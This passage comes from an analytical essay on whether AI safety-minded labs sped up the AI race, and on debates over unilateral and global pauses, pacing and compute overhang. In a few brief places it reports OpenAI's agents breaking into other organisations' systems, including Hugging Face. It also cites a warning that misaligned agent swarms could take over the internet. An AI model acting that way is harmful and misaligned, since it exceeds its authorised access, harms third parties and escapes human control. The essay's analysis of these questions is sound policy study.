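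The language models also brought in investment. OpenAI started as a non-profit, but now says it had to change its structure to attract the capital it needed. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Bill Gates had been the holdout among Microsoft's decision-makers, but Hao reports that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 that April swayed him enough for the deal to go through.

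### ChatGPT and the arrival of Anthropic

Amodei and his allies founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $124 million that May. They trained the first version of their chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it because they didn't want to add to the excitement about AI. That excitement grew anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's leaders declared a "code red" and merged their two AI divisions, while Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models.

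Competition was part of the reason for OpenAI's haste. In an email to the board on 1 October 2022, Altman proposed publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability AI or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the email on his blog.

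Hao has also reported that OpenAI's managers rushed ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. This is the most direct evidence that adding a careful competitor sped up the race. If the report is right, Anthropic had this effect with a product it had decided not to sell. But Altman's email shows that OpenAI was worried about other companies too, so it might have hurried without Anthropic.

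Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and gradually became a full competitor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its early investors, had believed after talks with Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees later said that this had been a tendency, not a commitment. Either way, it had ended by March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as the most capable model available.

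Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, and its revenue grew tenfold in each of three successive years. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, its valuation had reached $1.5 trillion by November 2026, when it went public. Some of Anthropic's funding and revenue would have gone to other AI companies if it hadn't existed, but nobody knows how much.

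Anthropic's reputation for safety also attracts people whom other labs might not. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years studying AI risk for a grant-making organisation, explains why he is joining the company to help design Claude's character. Unlike OpenAI's recruits of 2015, he wasn't choosing between rival AI companies. His job isn't to make models more capable, so a hire like this adds to the race mainly by improving the company's product and reputation.

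### How much faster?

Nobody has measured the acceleration. Critics have guessed that OpenAI and the people who left it for Anthropic brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Their best argument is that richer companies had the chance to scale up language models but didn't. Google invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT, in 2017. The *Book review* says that DeepMind underestimated the benefits of scale in about 2019 and fell behind for a while. Hao concludes from her reporting that no other company or investor, in Silicon Valley or in China, would have spent so much on scaling before ChatGPT showed that the investment paid off.

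A crude calculation from model sizes gives a smaller figure. In February 2019, the largest published language model of the standard design was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. A year later, it was a Microsoft model with 17 billion. At that rate of growth, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in about January 2021, eight months after OpenAI did.

This calculation probably understates how much OpenAI sped up the race. Other companies were building larger models partly because GPT-2 had worked so well, and the trend might have been slower without OpenAI. Parameters are also a poor measure of capability, and we can't infer from a trend in research models when an executive would have approved a budget.

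It seems easier to argue that the race would have started a year or two later without ChatGPT than that it would have started much later. Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but hadn't released it to the public. Two of the engineers behind Google's work left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Anthropic had also built Claude, so at least three other companies had the technology, and one popular product would have been enough to start the race. We can't infer from this how good those products would have been if OpenAI had never trained or described GPT-3.

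The case that safety-minded people sped up AI before 2023 is fairly strong, but the speedup could be anywhere from months to several years. The case that Anthropic as a company did so is weaker. Its founders had their largest effect while still at OpenAI. By the time Claude was competing for customers, Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers were already racing as fast as they could, so another competitor couldn't speed them up much.

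### What has the "race to the top" achieved?

The labs' bet could still succeed even if they sped up the race, because they may have gained something in return for the lost time. Amodei calls Anthropic's aim a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for everyone by showing that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed. He says he has learned repeatedly that this works far better for a company at the frontier.

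The main evidence is a series of similar safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the dangerous abilities that tests find in a model, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The later two have the same general structure as Anthropic's policy, so its example may have influenced them. But the dates also fit the explanation in *Two Anthropics* that the companies were responding in parallel to similar pressure from regulators. The British government, for instance, pressed AI companies to publish safety policies before the summit it held in November 2023.

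*Two Anthropics* also proposes a more demanding test, which is whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities. It concludes that the evidence up to May 2026 leaned towards capabilities spreading faster. A safety-focused lab can also lead its rivals to weaken their safety policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and rivals that copy its policies can copy that change too.

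CA23 (2026) rejects Anthropic's strategy in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, but still gives the company some credit. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that Anthropic's models are obviously better aligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. CA23 also considers commercial success extremely useful for influencing policy.

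CA23 also offers some defence of Anthropic's plan as a whole. It argues that securing humanity's future is very hard and that Anthropic has one of the few plans laid out from start to finish. It says the plan might even be the best available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. It adds that people today aren't especially moral, which could be a reason for a company with good values to gather power. That last point will reassure only readers who trust Anthropic, and it is close to what other critics fear most about the company.

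Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise thinks that Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if they are out of reach. In terms of the threshold formula, Anthropic's favoured scenario is one in which alignment is difficult enough for a careful lab to matter and easy enough for it to succeed. Its own staff can't say that this scenario is the actual one. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote in September 2026 that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

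Anthropic's record on policy is mixed. It supported SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier AI developers, when regulating AI was unpopular, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It has also backed export controls on chips. But in 2026 it gave congressional offices a draft federal bill that would have overridden many state laws, and Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply from the company's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law.

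These benefits are hard to compare with a year of lost time. The labs backfired only if an extra year or two would have been worth more than the policies, research and laws they helped to produce. That seems likely if alignment is very hard, because the policies are fairly weak and the research hasn't yielded a solution. If alignment is only moderately hard, having careful people at the leading companies could easily be worth more than the time.

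### How much lead is there to spend?

The bet is also meant to give a safety-focused lab a lead it can use for safety work, but no lab has yet delivered this benefit. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company's real strategy is to race to build the most capable AI it can control, pause for alignment research, then let AI improve itself from there and gamble on using the result for some decisive act.

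Alexander (2026) explains in *Against SURA* that the pause would come late so that researchers could get help from AI systems close to superintelligence. This should make each week of the pause more productive than a week of research today.

CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have a lead of less than one month to use. That is believable because the frontier has become more crowded. Patience (2026) reported in *Edition 15* that in October 2026 Meta released its first model to rank alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lab could have a larger lead in models it hasn't released. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that Anthropic's best internal models were speeding up its engineers more than OpenAI's were. A reader disagreed, having found OpenAI's public models better at the hardest technical work, and outsiders have no good way to settle the question.

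A month is far less time than some researchers think the work requires. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. AI would have to speed up safety research 60-fold to fit even five years of it into one month.

Careful companies could gain more time by pausing together. How much they gain would depend on their joint lead over the next competitor, and Alexander gives two months and six months as examples. Some people at OpenAI want more restraint. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios describes executives and researchers at the leading labs as asking governments and rivals to impose the restraint that they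 can't safely adopt alone. This would help if they acted on it, but the plan would then rely on rivals' cooperation rather than on staying ahead of them.

Anthropic has offered to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this a first small step and an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes six generations of models during the period of rapid self-improvement, so the waits would add up to 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic could keep using its older models for the same research.

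### The statement of November 2026

The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They say the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for self-serving regulation and used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

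The announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the group a "rare coalition". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the group includes both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. The signatories include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc.

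Some of the signatories are accelerationists, who would hardly object to a lab for speeding up AI, so the statement doesn't show that all 1,000 signatories think Anthropic has done so. The signatories share a distrust of a company that seeks power in the name of safety. But two of their charges bear on the speed of the race. Safety branding makes the race faster if it brings in money and staff that would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI. The Center for AI Safety also says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, which would encourage them to fund more of it. The critics haven't shown how many investors or employees came because of the branding.

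Amodei had set out Anthropic's case a month earlier, in reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. He listed steps the company had taken in the past year at a cost to its business: putting strict filters on biological information, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US defence department. He admitted some mistakes but defended the overall record. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps cost the company a lot, but thinks circumstances forced it to take several of them.

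The list shows that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but Calvin had also listed things that make AI arrive sooner. These included $500 billion of compute deals, a team designing the company's own chips and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also noted that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call to pace the frontier. That may clear him of hypocrisy, but a lab would speed up the race through ordinary business at this scale.

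Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, makes a different complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026). He isn't sure what is right for someone who believes they can build a deadly technology more safely than their competitors, but he is sure they must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, a lab that joined the race because it thought the race would happen anyway should be working hardest to make it avoidable. Closing the lab might not achieve that, since its competitors would keep their chips and could hire its researchers.

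## If the careful stop alone, do the careless take the lead?

Soares wants a careful lab to do everything it can to end the race. Other critics want careful people to stop building frontier AI at once, whatever their rivals do. Such a unilateral stop could mean an employee resigning, a company halting its training runs, or a country restricting AI development within its borders. In the critics' favoured scenario, this persuades others to stop too. The alleged backfire is that nobody follows and less careful developers take the lead.

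Many arguments about pausing AI never reach this question. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, an opponent objects that China would race ahead during a pause, which exasperates the supporter because the proposed pause would bind China too. The objection does apply to stopping unilaterally, and by autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, saw growing support for that among people worried about AI. He named the position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argued in *Against SURA* that it would do harm.

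### Plan A and Plan C

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alexander's definition of SURA, which makes demands on people, companies and countries that already take the alignment problem seriously. Under this definition, companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Employees must quit even if they work on safety or think their company is morally better than its competitors. Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect a rival such as China to continue.

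Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His Plan C is what happens without one. In Buterin's summary of Plan C (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the companies that care about alignment first widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up.

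Plan A, a global pause, needs public alarm, well-informed politicians and technology for checking compliance. Plan C needs companies that take alignment seriously to be ahead. A researcher who resigns publicly may help Plan A, but leaves one fewer careful person at the companies Plan C depends on. Alexander thinks Plan A probably won't happen and that much of our chance of a good outcome comes from Plan C, so he objects to wrecking Plan C for a better chance at Plan A. He also doubts that SURA helps Plan A.

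Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% with the pause and 30% under Plan C. The overall risk is then 27.5%. Now suppose a wave of resignations doubles the chance of a pause to 20%. If it also raises the risk under Plan C to 35%, the overall risk rises to 29%, and the resignations have backfired. If the risk under Plan C rises only to 32%, the overall risk falls to 26.6%.

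Someone who puts the risk under Plan C at 90% has little reason to protect that plan. Even if the resignations made Plan C certain to fail, the overall risk would still fall slightly, from 81.5% to 81%. Alexander recognises this. Mowshowitz summarises him as saying that SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of these beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, that racing wastes valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause.

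### How much would Plan C lose?

Mowshowitz agrees that the world needs a fallback and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if everybody followed SURA exactly. But no single employee decides whether everybody follows it. Mowshowitz thinks it is unclear whether one more resignation or public call to stop would help or hurt, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C.

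It is plausible that early resignations from a lab help while later ones do harm, because the benefits and harms don't grow at the same rate. The first few resignations make news, but the fiftieth probably doesn't. A safety team of 50 can easily spare one member but can hardly spare its last five. But a call to quit has the most effect on the people who worry most, so a lab could lose its most careful staff well before it loses many people.

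The size of the loss also depends on how much of a lead there is. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will have less than a month to spend, Plan C offers a very short pause and there is not much to wreck. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, takes Alexander's side and gives the lead a larger role. He argues that companies need it to afford precautions all along, such as closer monitoring during training and delays whenever a situation looks risky. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

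The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this, since a smaller lead made disaster more likely. But in that model a leader's restraint backfired only if the new leader was careless for some reason other than competition, so whether Anthropic's restraint would backfire depends largely on what its rivals are like. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) notes that OpenAI has had to pause training and has cancelled a release over safety concerns, so it isn't indifferent to danger. But it did so after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which suggests that it reacts to danger more than it anticipates it.

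Decker's main argument is that a stop now would waste the lead on models that will later look harmless, because he sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. He compares it to OpenAI's reluctance to release GPT-2 in 2019, which he now finds rather silly. This is an argument for stopping later, and it depends on the three-year estimate. He also argues that a pause to solve alignment would never end, because nobody will ever know for certain that it is solved. But the same uncertainty is a problem for his own side's Plan C, which also includes a pause for alignment work. Its leaders would have to release their system without knowing whether the work had succeeded.

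### What have resignations and warnings changed?

Mowshowitz thinks people who quit major labs while raising the alarm obviously have an effect. Public warnings came before some visible changes in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. In September Amodei took up the letter's phrase and called for slower progress. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). By the end of November, the White House had published an accord that advocated outside evaluators inside AI companies and had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

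It is hard to credit resignations with much of this. The people who signed the letter raised awareness while still employed, so they could speak with inside knowledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei attributed his change of mind to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He didn't mention anyone's resignation. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them, and news like that would have alarmed politicians without any help from former employees.

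Resignations may still have contributed to the mood in which executives and officials acted. The harm Alexander fears would be even harder to observe, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab makes worse decisions after its worried employees leave. Decker suspects a different harm. If critics treat work at a lab as incompatible with being a decent person, he argues, companies will hear every warning as a ploy, like a ceasefire request from an enemy at a disadvantage. The events of the autumn give his theory little support, since the heads of three leading companies endorsed some form of slowdown while many critics were condemning them. But they could easily endorse a slowdown that would also bind their competitors.

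### Stopping with a way back

The version of SURA that Alexander attacks has no plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that this makes it a straw man. Irving describes a better kind of stop, in which a frontier lab announces that it has halted its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The lab keeps its staff and moves them to alignment research and to products based on existing models. If other developers don't follow, it resumes training.

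Irving's version avoids much of the damage to Plan C, since the careful people stay at the company, which keeps earning money. It reduces the loss *L* in the threshold formula. Suppose a stop gains 6 points when others follow and loses 6 when they don't. If the option to resume cuts that loss to 1 point, the break-even chance that others follow falls from 50% to 14%.

A company might instead promise to pause if its rivals do, which looks safer because it gives up nothing in advance. Irving argues that such a promise isn't necessarily easier to get. The company would have to commit to acting on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. A company that stops unconditionally can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then work with other companies and governments on a definition that suits them all.

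A stop that the company can reverse puts less pressure on rivals than a permanent one, because rivals who expect it to end in three months can wait it out. The company must also judge at some point whether the others have followed, and the evidence will again be ambiguous. If one competitor has halted its largest runs while another has only promised to think about it, managers who want to resume will find a reason to. Still, a limited trial would show something about how rivals respond, which nobody knows at present.

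### Who counts as careful?

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He compares it with the position of people who bluntly say they want America to dominate AI. Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks both plans amount in practice to the claim that we are the good guys, so we should build dangerous AI before the bad guys do.

Buterin uses one of Alexander's own ideas to argue against him. In the 2010s, Alexander urged people to prefer "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is one, at least in good conditions, whereas violence works equally well for both. Buterin counts Plan C among the methods that anyone who feels sure of being right can use. If every developer follows it, they all race, each expecting to be the one that pauses responsibly at the end.

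*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply, in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. He rejects the idea that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He thinks both main American parties are vicious but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think one should disarm while its enemies keep theirs. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army.

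Pace answers with analogies of his own. In one, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, a social network is so addictive that it is killing its users. Some people build an equally deadly competitor, which they plan to make safe once everybody has joined.

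The analogies differ in how dangerous the better side's project is. Electing the lesser evil doesn't endanger everyone, whereas in Pace's stories the well-meaning project could be as deadly as its competitor. The dispute is therefore partly about how much safer the world is if a careful company builds the first dangerous AI. In the earlier example of founding a lab, the careful company halved the risk from 30% to 15%, so giving up its one-in-three chance of being first would add 5 percentage points to the risk. If the company lowered the risk only to 27%, giving up that chance would add 1 point, and a modest delay to the race could make up for it.

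Some supporters of SURA would reject this way of deciding. Mowshowitz doesn't generally judge actions by fixed moral rules, but he thinks that building something that might kill everyone looks evil by such rules. Someone can hold that view and still accept that quitting makes the world slightly more dangerous, so the view offers a moral reason to stop but doesn't rebut the claim that stopping backfires.

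### When a country stops alone

Unlike a company, a country can make all its developers slow down together, but it still has to worry about foreign rivals. In the United States, that debate is almost entirely about China. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position. He has also argued that a "second-best" pause, which is confined to one country and has no safeguards against its rivals, is worse than no pause at all. One reason is that a country that uses up its lead on an early stop has less room to slow down later, when the danger is greater and safety researchers have better models to work on.

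This would be right if China kept going at full speed, no agreement followed and safety research achieved little in the meantime. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues dispute the first condition. Chinese companies learn from American ones by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and could also steal models and methods. If American models stopped improving, there would be less to copy. If the United States led by eight months and stopped for six, China would cut the lead to two months at full speed, but only to five at half speed.

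Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Their bill resembles the second-best pause that Leicht warns about, but it includes some protection against rivals, an export clause that would keep American AI hardware from countries without comparable laws. The clause could not affect chips that China already has or makes itself.

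Even with its export clause, the bill would let companies go on training frontier models in their existing data centres, so the most dangerous research would continue while American compute stopped growing. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute to China's one. If the American total stayed at nine while China's doubled every year, the ratio would fall to 4.5 to 1 after one year and 2.25 to 1 after two. Such a moratorium could eventually slow AI, because bigger models need more chips, but it would first reduce the advantage that would let America slow down research more safely.

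### How large is the American margin?

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, defends a form of pacing in which labs continue to deploy AI. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this advantage matters far more than a few months' lead in research. Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at 10 to 1.

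Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a smaller edge than the country as a whole has. He estimates that its research would be only about 1.9 times as fast if both labs had equally capable models, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the compute doubles the speed and 3.5 times the compute multiplies it by 1.87.

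By the same rule, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it instead put 57% of its compute into research, twice what the Chinese lab uses, it would be about 1.4 times as fast. If the United States used up a six-month lead and then returned to full speed, it would move at 1.9 times China's pace. It would then gain 0.9 months of lead every month and recover the six months in less than seven.

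Parrack adds that pacing might barely slow labs down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid such delays. It would also give labs time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could wipe out the American lead overnight.

Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units against 0.5). If three American labs each matched it, the United States would still have 15 times as much.

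Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while America can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports this objection, arguing that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in at least one lab. It judges that China had enough to match the largest American training runs of the time. Suppose the leading American lab has a fifth of the country's compute, or 1.8 units. Its Chinese counterpart then has about 0.5. If China gave that lab all its compute, the American lab's compute advantage would shrink from 3.5 times to 1.8 times, and its speed advantage from 1.9 times to about 1.3 times. If the American lab had only a ninth of the national total, it would have no advantage.

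Parrack also asks what happens if export controls fail while America is slowing down, or if America misjudges its position and China pulls ahead. Moderate changes in the compute ratio don't affect the speed estimate much. If the edge per lab shrank in proportion, RAND's ratio would still give an advantage of about 1.6. A mistake about who is ahead could be worse. The 1.9 estimate assumes equally capable models, and once AI does much of the research, a lab with better models may be faster despite having fewer chips. Having nine times as many AI workers would also help little if the other side's were far more capable.

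Given these numbers, the United States is fairly unlikely to lose to China by slowing down somewhat. They are much weaker evidence that it could stop completely without losing, because a compute advantage can't speed up research that isn't happening. The advantage also doesn't protect an American company that acts alone, because its closest competitors are other American companies with plenty of chips. Backfire is therefore a more serious danger for a company that stops alone than for a country that slows all its companies together.

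### Amodei's plan and Lifland's

Amodei has tried to find a middle course in two essays. In the September essay, he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thinks models are now an excellent subject for study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

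Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first, the step least likely to make it lose a lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and he objects to an industry that polices itself. A slowdown that applies equally to all companies would tend to keep the leader in front, so Anthropic's rivals have some reason to be suspicious.

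*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

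Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators but reverses the order of the larger plan. He would have America pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Only if that failed and China seemed determined to race would he have America resume, as slowly as possible without losing. This is much like Irving's conditional stop, applied to a country. The pause might also make a deal easier by narrowing America's lead, since Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib would rather get China to agree by threatening to throttle trade.

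Lifland's group has estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain. The estimates are medians from a model of AI progress and are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

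Anthropic has also tried something closer to a unilateral stop. It delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland's group estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low.

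By that estimate, the delay is too short to let a careless developer take the lead or to make the world much safer. It might still set an example for competitors, but Amodei announced it only at the end of November, so they had hardly had time to respond by early December.

The larger proposals involve a trade-off between gaining time for alignment and keeping America's lead over China. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within a lead of 6 to 12 months, but the year or two that Amodei wants mostly would not. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the compute used for capabilities research would gain about a year, which they consider insufficient unless governments use it to agree on something more durable. America could extend its lead if China also slowed down, or rebuild it afterwards with its extra compute. Otherwise, Amodei's measures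 are modest enough to carry fairly little risk of losing the lead to China, but they don't provide the time he says alignment needs.

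## Would a worldwide pause leave the world in more danger when it ends?

If every major developer stopped at once, nobody would have to fear losing a lead. Critics instead argue that capability could jump when developers restart, and that safety researchers could spend the pause studying outdated models. They also argue that the pause might never end, or might end with worse people in charge, and that governments might need oppressive powers to enforce it.

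### What builds up during a pause

The compute overhang objection is that AI capabilities would jump suddenly when a pause ended. The size of the jump would depend on three things that make models more capable: better chips, bigger training budgets and more efficient algorithms. Chip designers could keep improving chips for other customers, but training budgets would stop growing because there would be nothing to train. Some research on algorithms could continue on small computers or in secret.

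If the same money buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, a developer's old budget would buy 2.7 times as much after a three-year pause. Without the pause, compute that grew fourfold a year would have reached 64 times its starting level. A developer that restarted on its old budget would therefore be far below the old trend.

Recent estimates of these rates are broadly similar. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year, so the same money buys 2.9 times as much after three years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* values OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion and puts its growth in dollar terms at about 2.2-fold a year. Since chips also get cheaper, the compute itself grows about 3.1-fold a year, or 31-fold in three years.

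Algorithms contribute almost as much to AI progress as chips and budgets combined. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a fixed amount of compute does the work of 2.8 times as much after one year and 23 times as much after three.

The table shows the jump at the end of a three-year pause, calculated by multiplying these gains. It also shows how much normal progress the jump equals and how much delay remains.

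| What continues during the pause | Jump at restart | Equivalent in normal progress | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips improve | 2.9-fold | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Chips improve, and algorithms improve at half speed | 14-fold | 14 months | 1.8 years |
| Chips improve, and developers keep buying more of them | 31-fold | 19 months | 1.4 years |
| Chips improve, and algorithms improve at full speed | 66-fold | 23 months | 1.1 years |
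| All three continue as before | 700-fold | 3 years | None |

In the last case, the pause gains no time, but AI only catches up to where it would have been without the pause. Any harm must come from the sudden jump, which leaves people no time to adjust to the levels of capability in between.

If only chips improve, researchers get three extra years with today's models and lose six months with later ones, so the pause does harm only if a month with the later models is worth more than six months now. If algorithms also improve at full speed, that threshold falls to about 1.6 months. Some safety researchers think work done when models are nearly dangerous is at least ten times as valuable, which would make even the smallest jump harmful if it removed those crucial months. But a jump removes the months just after the restart, and if the pause begins early, those months are fairly ordinary. A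 pause that begins when models are nearly dangerous could remove the crucial months, but it also gives researchers three years with those models, which makes the pause more valuable.

Developers' spending would also take time to catch up after a pause. A developer that restarted on its old budget would have about a tenth of the compute it would have had without the pause. Spending more wouldn't close that gap immediately. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and deploying the product. The developer could restart at the scale it would have reached without the pause only if it had kept buying chips in the meantime, for example to run its existing models for customers.

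### Would developers catch up?

The table assumes that developers can turn extra compute into better models immediately. In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman contrasts this with a model in which progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. If a model the size of GPT-4 would have been much worse had it been trained in 2018, compute alone doesn't let developers skip ahead.

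Stein-Perlman gives several reasons to doubt that developers would fully catch up with the earlier trend after a pause. Developers learn from each training run how to do a bigger one. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, researchers and useful data, and they speed up research. A pause would interrupt all of this, so developers would miss years of work that the trend depends on.

A jump also requires the limit to end suddenly, or developers to evade it. A law might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it in a panic about a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually. If the ceiling never rose faster than training compute grew before the limit, developers couldn't use their accumulated chips all at once, though they could still use any algorithms they had saved up.

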